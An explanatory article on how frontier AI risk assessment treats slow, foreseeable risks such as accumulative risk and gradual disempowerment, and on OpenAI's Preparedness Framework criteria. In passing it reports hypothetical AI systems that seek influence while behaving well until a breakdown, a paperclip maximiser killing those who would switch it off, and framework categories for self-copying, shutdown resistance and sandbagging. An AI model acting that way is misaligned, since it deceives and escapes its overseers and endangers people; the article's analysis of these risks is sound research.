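# How risk assessment for advanced AI treats slow-moving, foreseeable risks

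## What is a slow-moving, foreseeable risk, and how does it differ from a sudden shock?

A slow-moving risk is one whose harm or likelihood builds up over many steps rather than in one event. It is foreseeable if somebody has identified it in advance and described a path to harm, even if the timing and size remain uncertain. For example, people may come to depend on AI systems a little more each year, or models may get steadily better at breaking into computers, and specialists can describe the consequences long before they occur. Risk assessment for advanced AI examines how AI systems could cause serious harm, how bad that harm would be and how likely it is. Developers, government institutes, outside evaluators and forecasters do this work both before and after a model is released. Much of it concerns single events, such as a terrorist building a weapon with a model's help or an attack shutting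 down a power grid.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies both definitions to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. A drum of solvent in a warehouse is a hazard; the risk depends on how likely a fire is and how badly it could harm people nearby. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides risk assessment into three stages: identifying the sources of risk, analysing severity and likelihood, and evaluating whether the risk is acceptable. The definition of risk does not include speed, so two hazards with the same probability and severity carry the same risk, whether the harm takes an hour or thirty years.

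For AI companies, the main document is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks from its most capable models and deciding on safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Many frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are defined levels of model ability. When a model crosses one, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when its abilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and "Critical" when they bring a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new kind of threat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes these definitions, scores OpenAI's framework 0% for stating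 its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because OpenAI attaches no probability to any specific risk.

### Speed and foresight are separate questions

How fast does the harm arrive? Did anyone see it coming? People often run these together, and so do official definitions. UNDRR's *Definition* of a disaster, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, describes a slow-onset disaster as one that "emerges gradually over time". A sudden-onset disaster, in the same entry, starts with a hazardous event that "emerges quickly or unexpectedly". The trouble is the "or". Read literally, it makes a sudden-onset disaster out of a poison that seeped into a water supply for twenty years, provided nobody expected it. (The UK government's division of national risks into acute and chronic ones is a different split again.)

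Keeping the questions apart gives four combinations:

| | Foreseen | Not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Antibiotic resistance | Damage to the ozone layer, before 1974 |
| **Sudden** | A pandemic | The attacks of September 11, 2001 |

The speed of a harm depends mostly on the hazard, but whether people foresee it depends on what they know, which a single publication can change. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use of penicillin could breed resistant microbes, and resistance has spread for decades since. Sudden shocks can also be foreseen, and governments had pandemic plans well before 2020. Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, but Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that these gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. From that year the risk was both slow and foreseen, though nothing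 about the gases had changed.

A sudden shock, then, is a harmful event that unfolds faster than people can respond to it, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

### Black swans, gray rhinos and Cassandra

The best-known name for an unforeseen risk is the black swan, a term from the essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb. *Prologue to The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007) gives it three attributes. It is an outlier, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility"; it has an extreme impact; and people afterward make up explanations that make it look predictable. None of these attributes concerns speed, and Taleb's examples include the spread of the internet, which took years. In a footnote to a later edition of the prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb adds that no black swan is objective, since the September 11 attacks were one for the victims but not for the perpetrators.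 Any claim that a risk was or wasn't foreseen therefore needs to specify by whom.

Michele Wucker, a policy analyst and former financial journalist, coined "gray rhino" for dangers that the term "black swan" does not cover. Her book defines a gray rhino as "a highly probable, high-impact threat: something we ought to ..." (quoted in Kalb, 2016, *Q&A with Michele Wucker*). The publisher's description of *The Gray Rhino* adds that the threat is neglected. Speed is not part of this definition either. The publisher's examples include both Hurricane Katrina, which struck within days, and the slow upheaval that digital technology brought to the media business. Wucker's *gray rhino* page reports that Taleb has publicly agreed that the pandemic and financial crisis of 2020 were not a black swan.

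Wucker complains that decision-makers use the black swan as an excuse ("nobody saw it coming"). Argentina's debt default was the case behind her idea of the gray rhino. In the talk *Move Over, Black Swan*, Wucker (2016) recalled visiting the country in early 2001, about nine months before the default, and writing about a proposal circulating on Wall Street to cut the debt by about 30 percent. Bankers told her privately that everybody thought the cut was necessary, but that they would lose their jobs for saying so. Nobody acted, and the creditors lost more than 70 percent. In Greece, by contrast, traders and bankers discussed the problem openly, and private creditors agreed to a large restructuring at the last minute, in early 2012. Wucker treats Greece as a gray rhino even though people dealt with it, which is somewhat at odds with making neglect part of the definition.

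Taleb lists the fall of the Soviet bloc among his black swans, while the description of Wucker's book lists the fall of the Soviet Union among events that were "evident well in advance". They can't both be right about the same observers. Taleb's third attribute addresses this problem, since almost any disaster looks obvious once it has happened. The sensible test is whether someone wrote down the path to harm beforehand, in a dated record. Argentina passes this test, on Wucker's account. For the Soviet Union, one would have to find the forecasts and then check how many equally confident forecasts of other collapses were wrong.

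Unlike Taleb and Wucker, the risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn built time into their definitions. In *Prometheus unbound*, they proposed judging a risk by its probability and damage along with further criteria, including how uncertain the estimates are, how widely the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether anyone can reverse it, and the "delay effect", the time between the initial event and the actual damage. They then grouped risks into classes with names from Greek myth. The Cassandra class, named after the prophetess whose true warnings nobody believed, holds risks that are likely, severe and long delayed. Climate change is the standard example. A large dam belongs in the Sword of Damocles class because a failure is unlikely but could happen at any moment and would cause enormous damage.

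Delayed harm differs slightly from gradual harm. A worker who breathes in asbestos may have no symptoms to act on for thirty years and then develop cancer. Antibiotic resistance builds gradually, and hospital laboratories find a slightly larger share of resistant samples each year. Both risks fit the Cassandra class, but only resistance can be measured before most of the harm has occurred.

### Slow build-up, sudden break

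The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss-based body that advises on risk policy, addressed gradual risks in its 2013 concept note, *Preparing for Future Catastrophes*, which the physicist Len Fisher wrote after a 2011 workshop. IRGC's *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences* summarises the note's argument that complex societies and economies inherently produce such risks, so some are inevitable. According to this summary, it is unclear whether anyone can predict them early enough to act, and the best defence, often the only one, is to build institutions that can adapt quickly when conditions change. The follow-up report, Nursimulu's (2015) *Governance of Slow-developing Catastrophic Risks*, defines them as risks whose development is "hardly discernible at first or by non-experts" and may lead to a critical transition,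 a lasting shift of the whole system into a different state.

Feedback can turn a slow change into a sudden one. Negative feedback pushes a system back to where it was, and positive feedback pushes it further in the direction it is already going. In a shallow lake, water plants keep the water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. Fertiliser can run in from the fields for years while the lake looks much the same. Once the fertiliser passes a certain level, algae cloud the water, the plants die for lack of light, and their death clouds the water further. The lake can then turn murky quickly, and cutting the fertiliser back to last year's level won't clear it.

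"Slow-developing" in the IRGC's sense describes the build-up. The damage may be abrupt, whereas in a slow-onset disaster in the UN's sense, such as a drought, the damage is gradual too. It may be possible to detect an approaching tipping point, because a system close to tipping recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and careful measurement can pick this up. Fisher (2017), in *Global Challenges*, credits the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues with developing this approach in the 2000s. But participants in a 2013 IRGC workshop were cautious, since complexity and noise make the timing and impact of such shifts hard to predict, even when the shift itself is foreseeable.

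Climate change is the large-scale version. Temperatures rise by small amounts, and Global Challenges Foundation's *Catastrophic Climate Change* (2025) describes how the warming pushes parts of the Earth system toward tipping points, with coral reefs among the places at risk. Is that slow or sudden? It is a slow-moving risk that may end in a sudden shock, and there is no contradiction in using both terms, provided one says which part each describes. AI-assisted cyberattacks have a similar shape. The ability climbs from one model release to the next, while an attack that draws on it may take minutes. Nearly all the chances for prevention lie in the climb. (Harm can also pile up from many small injuries with no break at the end, one form of what AI researchers call accumulative risk.)

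### Slow compared with what?

Epidemics are also hard to classify. The UN entry lists epidemic disease as slow-onset, along with drought and sea-level rise, while the table above classes a pandemic as sudden. An epidemic is slow compared with an earthquake, but the new coronavirus still spread faster than people could respond to it. Scientists published its genetic sequence in January 2020, and the first Western regulator authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. That was a record for vaccine development, but the official death count had already reached about one and a half million. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) lists the capacity to bypass established responses as a trait of hazards that can lead to global catastrophe.

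What matters for prevention is lead time: the time between recognising a risk and the last date at which action can still prevent the harm. That last date usually falls well before the harm, because countermeasures take time to work. If the harm arrives at time *T*, a countermeasure needs a period *w* to take effect, and someone recognises the risk at time *r*, then

lead time = (*T* − *w*) − *r*.

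Prevention is possible only if the responsible institution can decide and begin within that span.

Even when serious harm is two years away, there can be too little time to prevent it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a dangerous ability doubles every six months and is now at one sixteenth of the level at which serious harm begins. It will reach that level in four doublings, or two years. If the defence, such as replacing vulnerable software across an industry, takes 15 months, the lead time before that work must start is nine months. A regulator that needs a year to pass a rule first will start the work three months too late. Had someone raised the alarm one doubling earlier, at one thirty-second of the dangerous level, the lead time would have been 15 months and the regulator would have had three months to spare.

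In practice, nobody knows *T* exactly. Seismologists can say that a fault will produce a large earthquake but not when, so the lead time for strengthening buildings might be fifty years or a week. Planners can only estimate a range for *T*, and cautious ones work from the short end.

People may also fail to recognize a slow-moving risk. The economist Diane Coyle (2021), drawing on Stefan Zweig's memoir of Europe before the Second World War, notes that people can watch things get worse for a long time without reacting. Wucker describes the same pattern as a paradox, in which people are least likely to act early, when action costs least and is most likely to work. Delay isn't always foolish. Bengio and colleagues call the problem for AI an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that moves too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society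 exposed. Waiting does provide better evidence, but it leaves less time to act.

OpenAI's framework has at least one passage that measures speed relative to what overseers can manage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes its description of the critical level for AI self-improvement, which concerns new capabilities and risks emerging so fast that "our current oversight practices are insufficient" to find and deal with them. The passage gives no number of months, so a process that runs for several years may still be too fast. By the same measure, even antibiotic resistance, the textbook slow risk, doesn't always count as slow, because a new antibiotic commonly takes ten to fifteen years to develop and resistant bacteria have often appeared within a few years of a drug's release.

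## Which AI risks are said to build up slowly, and how strong is the case?

Researchers have described two main ways advanced AI could gradually cause a catastrophe. In one, many moderate harms weaken society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived. In the other, even without a shock, people lose influence over the economy, culture and government because AI systems take over work that those institutions used to need people to do. Both accounts rest on reasoning and imagined scenarios, with some support from history. Nobody has seen either process run to its end, and much of the dispute is about whether people would notice and stop it before then.

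### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is one that could end in human extinction or in a decline from which humanity never recovers. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) points out that writers on AI usually picture such a catastrophe as abrupt. The existential risk scholar Toby Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", which rules out one made of many parts. Kasirzadeh calls this view the decisive hypothesis. The usual example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips. It seizes the world's resources and kills the people who might switch it off.

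Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions wears down society's ability to recover, until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The disruptions come from many ordinary AI systems, each affecting its own part of society, and they make one another worse. Researchers usually treat such harms (manipulation, surveillance, job losses) as a matter of AI ethics, separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake, because the harms that ethicists study may be early stages of the catastrophe that others fear. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total.

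She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Criminals break into household devices, including mirrors and refrigerators, and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Fabricated videos are so common that rational public debate has become nearly impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People who have stopped trusting official information riot, governments are too busy at home to coordinate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

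The cyberattack is the triggering event. Under this hypothesis, the trigger's size matters less than how fragile society has become, and Kasirzadeh writes that even a "modest perturbation" could be enough. Her scenario doesn't test that claim very well, since a simultaneous attack on three continents would do terrible damage to a healthy society too.

Suppose a country can cope with a month without electricity, and the yearly chance of an attack causing a longer blackout is one in a thousand. Over a decade, people's savings shrink, hospitals stop keeping paper records and neighbours stop trusting each other, until the country can cope with only a week. If the yearly chance of an attack causing a blackout longer than a week is one in fifty, the yearly risk of collapse has risen twentyfold. An assessment of the attackers alone would miss this increase, because they are no more capable than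 before.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, so a modern collapse need not be existential. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a regional outbreak became a global emergency. The pandemic does show how quickly disruption spreads, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be. She also allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, which covers catastrophes short of existential and is much easier to defend.

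The other objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh argues that this complexity calls for better monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. However, she leaves open how to set the critical thresholds. Until someone works that out, those bodies could report that things were getting worse but not how close society was to collapse.

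### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's catastrophe still depends on a sudden triggering event. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without one, even if AI improves only in small steps and no group of AI systems ever conspires to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that large social systems currently serve people fairly well. Farms grow food that people want to eat, and most governments provide roads and police. In AI research, a system is "aligned" if it does what people want, and they apply the word to economies, cultures and states. They don't claim this alignment is perfect or guaranteed; states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide.

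These systems serve people partly because people deliberately control them, as when they vote or choose what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and a dictator has to worry about whether soldiers will obey an order to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this dependence because they have never seen a society without it.

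The nearest thing to a test is the rentier state, a country whose government gets its revenue from oil or other natural resources instead of taxing its people. Such governments can often ignore their citizens, which fits the argument. Norway is an exception, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Even the harshest oil states need human soldiers and officials, so oil revenue removes only some of the dependence on people that AI might remove.

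In the next step of the argument, AI removes the need for people. If a machine does a job better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them. Ministries and armies face similar pressure from foreign rivals. People can lose influence this way without anyone intending it. A state that taxes the profits of AI companies would have little financial reason to care whether its citizens are content or represented.

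AI may also make existing faults worse, even if it introduces no new bad incentives. Advertising already pays websites for attention whether or not readers benefit, and a more capable system would earn that money more efficiently.

The separate problems then make each other worse, because each of the usual remedies depends on another system that is weakening at the same time. People who are losing economic power might turn to the state for protection. But the companies that profit from replacing them can spend those profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and favourable laws would then bring them more money. AI could also give governments far more influence over what citizens believe and do, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

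At the end of this process, people can't meaningfully command resources or affect outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues add that keeping people alive and well takes a large share of the world's resources, so a civilisation that no longer responded to human wishes might stop providing even food. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a more specific account of how correction fails, using an imagined world of about 2049. In that world, once automated systems allocate resources, human deliberation seems slow and expensive, so institutions cut it. People can then no longer contest that decision, which makes the loss permanent. This is a proposed causal chain, not a finding, though organisations do already remove review stages to save time, which resembles its first step.

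The strength of the case depends on how much of the good treatment people receive comes from their usefulness, which nobody has measured. In a later post, *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit (2025) makes the strong claim that civilisation serves people mostly because they are extremely useful to it. This view has difficulty explaining why rich democracies spend enormous sums on retired people, who do little paid work. They do so partly because retired people vote and partly because everyone else expects to grow old. Perhaps the pensions would not survive in a country where nobody was useful. But if usefulness explains only a third of people's good treatment, losing it would be a serious problem without ending human influence.

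The version of the argument that Kulveit and colleagues published at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, is a position paper, meaning one that defends a view, and it contains no probability estimate. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud gave his personal judgement that there is a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

### An earlier version of the argument

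Much of this appeared in *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019). In one of its two parts, "going out with a whimper", AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure. Police forces, for instance, reduce reported crimes without necessarily reducing crime. For a while people fix the measures as they go wrong, but eventually the systems become too complicated for anyone to fix, and human intentions no longer shape society. Because people do get richer for some of this time, even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong.

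"Going out with a bang" concerns AI systems that have come to seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while good behaviour brings them influence, but their incentives change once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many systems failing together. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, which is close to Kasirzadeh's triggering event. He adds that if people deal with every small failure promptly, there may be no medium-sized failure to alarm them before the large one.

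Christiano differs from Kulveit and colleagues mainly by describing what happens if researchers fail at "intent alignment", meaning that they can't build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues say that even aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. Most of the published criticism is of this stronger claim.

### Owners and voters

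In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that AI may leave people without wages but notes that some of them will still own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, cheap copying may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that at more than 50%. As customers, the owners would also decide which films and companions AI systems produce.

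On this reasoning, humanity as a whole keeps its share, but most people may not. Davidson accepts this and concludes that the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a small number of owners, executives and officials. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite solved technical alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He calls his notes "very rough", and the ratio is not based on a calculation. For the many people who own almost nothing, it would make little practical difference whether a few humans held power or none did. The distinction does matter for prevention, because a tax on capital could address concentrated ownership but not a machine economy that even its owners didn't control.

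Ownership would last only as long as a state enforced it, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have taken property before. Formal power can also outlive real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king doesn't decide how to spend the money. But English kings lost their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, so they are a poor example of losing control gradually without anyone noticing.

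Voters have a simpler defence, which is to elect a party that promises everyone a payment from the profits of AI companies. Such a party ought to be popular, and people don't need a job to vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that money and AI-made media would shape what voters want before they vote. Similarly, in Kasirzadeh's scenario, a universal basic income falls short because companies resist the taxes. But democracies have built large welfare states even though companies resist taxes. To make this part of the argument convincing, someone would have to show why the first few elections after mass job losses would favour the companies, when voters would still have most of their present influence.

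Another view is that a peaceful loss of power might not be a tragedy. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post announcing the paper, Matthew Barnett compared humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence through the industrial revolution. Few people now regret that change. The comparison supports this view if humanity's successors are beings whose lives matter and who treat people decently. It is less reassuring about human safety, because the aristocrats lost their privileges in a society that still needed human workers and gave former aristocrats the same rights as everyone else.

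### AI systems that defend their users

If AI systems do what their users want, a user could ask one whether society was heading for trouble and what to do about it. Davidson suggests that everyone could have a system that represents their political interests. He also argues that well-advised leaders would have little trouble cooperating and would be unlikely to compete so viciously that they all lost control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and their leaders would face the same choice repeatedly. This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating once, but cooperation can hold because the other side can punish cheating later.

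Kulveit and colleagues include such helpers among their proposed remedies, as AI delegates that speak for people's interests. But they doubt whether good helpers for individuals would produce a good outcome for everyone. Two companies in a lawsuit may each have an excellent and loyal lawyer and still both end up poorer. An AI system in a tax office or a bank would also work for the institution, so its alignment with its designers' intentions would not guarantee a good outcome for the citizen or customer.

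Davidson gives another reply to his own objection, which he found more convincing than he expected. It describes a world with about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models for sale. Many customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down uncomfortable facts. Truthful systems remain available, and their advice could save people, but most choose not to buy these systems and dismiss the warnings as insults from people who think themselves superior. Over time they adopt beliefs that make their choices look sensible.

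*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations to see whether people already let chatbots override their judgement. It counts people as disempowered when, for example, they end up with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own. Merely deferring to an AI system, such as by following good advice about a tax form, doesn't count. The study also describes how individual cases of disempowerment might add up. Teams of people and AI systems could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output no longer reflected human values, and more and more important work would then drift away from those values. The conversations are evidence only of the individual cases, and the study treats society-wide disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive.

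### Time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that society will have decades to adapt to AI. They call their view "AI as normal technology" and compare AI to electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the effects would be slow even if AI's abilities improved rapidly, because a better model changes little until people put it to use. Developers have to turn the model into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws may have to change. Each of these stages limits how quickly AI can affect society. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are well known.

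When an invention takes many steps to affect society, people have many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the ability to absorb and respond to harm, over trying to predict and prevent every problem. They apply this advice to both diffuse and catastrophic risks. They also doubt that anyone can foresee social effects well. Most observers failed to expect AI companions or the delusions that flattering chatbots can feed. Many did predict that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, but this had not materialised when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025. If they are right, a list of slow-moving AI risks drawn up today may omit some real risks and include several that never materialise.

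Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about a slow process, so slowness alone doesn't answer it. The two sides disagree about what happens to people's ability to intervene during those decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep it, and acknowledge that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

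Davidson would leave much of the work on gradual problems until later, because they will be easier to understand once they begin and better AI systems could by then help with them. He thinks plans against an AI takeover or a coup have to be ready beforehand, since it may be too late to respond once the danger is visible.

Waiting for better evidence is reasonable if it doesn't make the remedy slower, but it might, and then the remedy needs more time while less time remains. Suppose, for illustration, that an irreversible loss of control is 20 years away and that restoring human staff to the important positions would take five years. The work must begin within 15 years. But if few trained people remain after ten years of automation, and restoring them would take 12 years, the work should have begun by year eight. Anyone who waited until year ten for better evidence is too late, although the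 harm is still ten years away.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička argues from sociology that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He says this treats society as passive, although people strike, protest, form parties and pass laws. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries and who mentions citizens resisting surveillance, though in her account the resistance only provokes more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that pressure on one institution spreads to the others, which makes the change hard to resist. A narrower version of Jedlička's criticism still holds, because both papers give reasons why resistance could fail but neither shows that it usually would.

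Resistance could also make the outcome less gradual. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives. In a bank run, for example, customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. If millions of people came to believe that they were about to lose their place in the economy, conflict might begin well before very advanced AI existed. Jedlička gives no probabilities and offers the historical parallels as illustrations, but they are a good reason to doubt any forecast in which human influence declines smoothly for thirty years.

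### Candidate risks

The broad arguments combine several risks, and the strength of the evidence varies greatly between them. The case is strongest where people can already measure part of the build-up, and it gets weaker with each further step toward permanent loss. For displaced labour, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out the steps as a flowchart: AI becomes capable, employers adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford to live. Most of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's basic needs, since no individual model causes the harm.

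The gradual weakening of human oversight may be the hardest of these risks to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of human control until they had already given up authority, and calls for a formal definition of disempowerment in military systems. Christiano imagined commanders discovering they had lost control when they gave an order and nothing happened.

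In the table, "observed" means only that the build-up is under way in some form. The irreversible stage remains a projection in every row.

| Candidate risk | What accumulates | What would make it irreversible | Observed or projected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI advice | Judgements that people hand over, and skills they stop practising | People can no longer tell good advice from bad, and those who try to decide for themselves lose out to those who don't | Observed in individual conversations; projected for society |
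| Displaced labour | Tasks and jobs that AI systems take over | Workers lose their income and bargaining power, and governments no longer depend on taxing wages | Early evidence is mixed; mass displacement is projected |
| Concentrated power | Wealth, computing power and decisions in few hands | Those in charge no longer need workers, soldiers or officials who could refuse to cooperate | Observed in the AI industry, where a few companies lead; projected for political control |
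| Weakening oversight | Decisions that people approve without really checking, or no longer see | Nobody has the knowledge or authority to overrule the systems | Mostly projected; no agreed measure |
| Rising cyber capability | Skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and the number of people who can use it | Published tools can't be recalled; an attack on a fragile society sets off a collapse | Growth in capability is observed; the collapse is projected |

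## Which risks do company frameworks and AI laws require developers to assess?

Of the candidate risks in the table above, only rising cyber capability is firmly established in the rules AI companies follow when they assess a model. Companies write some of these rules themselves and can change them at any time. Others are laws, or official codes on how to comply with a law. Nearly all of them focus on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control, and a few also cover manipulation. None of the main frameworks and laws requires every developer to assess the gradual loss of human influence, although the European code could cover it.

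### OpenAI's five criteria

The most explicit rules for choosing risks are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company revised in April 2025. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention, testing for it before major releases and preparing safeguards in advance, if the capability creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
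- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: the harm could mean thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools (OpenAI suggests those of 2021) at the same scale, by the same kind of actor or for the same cost.
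- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI tracks three capabilities on this basis: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It separately lists five "Research Categories" for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to deliberately underperform on tests. None of the five is about a gradual change in society.

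OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's framework. Meta's February 2025 version had four criteria nearly identical to OpenAI's, but it did not require a risk to be measurable. OpenAI added that requirement, which matters more for slow-moving risks than the criterion that mentions time.

### Would gradual disempowerment qualify?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a causal path from cheaper machine labour to the loss of human influence. OpenAI requires only that someone can identify such a path, even an unlikely one, so gradual disempowerment probably counts as plausible. It may not, though, because OpenAI looks for the path within a particular "capability area", and gradual disempowerment depends on a general ability to do people's jobs, which is much broader than an ability to find flaws in software.

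The biggest obstacle is measurement. A laboratory can test how much paid work a model does as well as a person, but the result wouldn't closely match the danger. If one country taxes AI companies' profits and keeps people in charge of its ministries, and another does neither, their citizens face very different risks even if both countries use the same model, with the same score on every capability test. OpenAI accepts imperfect measures for biological weapons, where tests have a milder form of this problem because a model that answers laboratory questions well is harmless until somebody with materials and bad intentions uses it.

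OpenAI has also been flexible about self-improvement. It justifies tracking that capability by citing a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" whose consequences may be hard to predict. One of its two tests for the Critical level is a lagging indicator, a measurement that changes only after the process has begun. On this test, a model reaches Critical if it produces a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024.

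A similar indicator could be written for disempowerment, such as the share of national income that goes to wages. OpenAI can measure how long its own research takes, but the wage share changes for many reasons, and no developer could work out how much of a decline its own model caused. The criterion as written therefore excludes gradual disempowerment, and a better test would not be enough to loosen it.

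Whether the harm meets OpenAI's minimum severity depends on which stage is counted. If people eventually can't secure food, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the deaths would far exceed the minimum. For most of the process, though, people lose influence while staying alive, and Christiano expects them to get richer for some of that time. Lost influence, such as votes that no longer affect anything, doesn't count toward the minimum because it is neither death nor economic damage.

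Even the economic part is ambiguous, because OpenAI doesn't specify whether damage means losses to some people or a net loss overall. Suppose automation lowers a country's yearly wages by $500 billion and raises profits by $700 billion. Workers would lose hundreds of billions of dollars, but the economy would grow by $200 billion.

The risk is clearly net new when treated as a single outcome, because no government in 2021 could have replaced its soldiers, officials and taxpayers with software. Its components look less new, since lobbying, surveillance, addictive media and automation were all familiar by then. An assessor who considered them one at a time might reject each as old and never consider their combined effect. OpenAI's wording about scale and cost partly addresses this problem, because an old harm can count as new if AI makes it much cheaper to cause.

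A harm that takes thirty years can still meet OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion if nobody can feasibly undo it. The disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe meets it because it is permanent. The criterion excludes slow harm that people could repair. Ten years of high unemployment, for example, could ruin millions of lives, but a government might still remedy it with jobs and benefits. An assessor could misapply the criterion by excluding a risk because remedies exist today. OpenAI's wording concerns the outcome "once realized", so early remedies don't disqualify a risk whose final stage is permanent.

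Exclusion results mainly from the measurability requirement and, to a lesser extent, from the definition of severe harm. Neither explains why disempowerment is missing from the Research Categories. It fits them well, because OpenAI created them partly for capabilities that "need more research and threat modeling" before anyone can measure them rigorously.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion, a risk that was closer to gradual harm. Under the first version of its framework, from December 2023, a model would have reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The April 2025 revision removed the category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

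OpenAI explained that it believes many of the problems of AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and that it found persuasion risks don't fit the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists what the company does instead: it sets out how its models should behave in a Model Spec, restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates covert influence operations.

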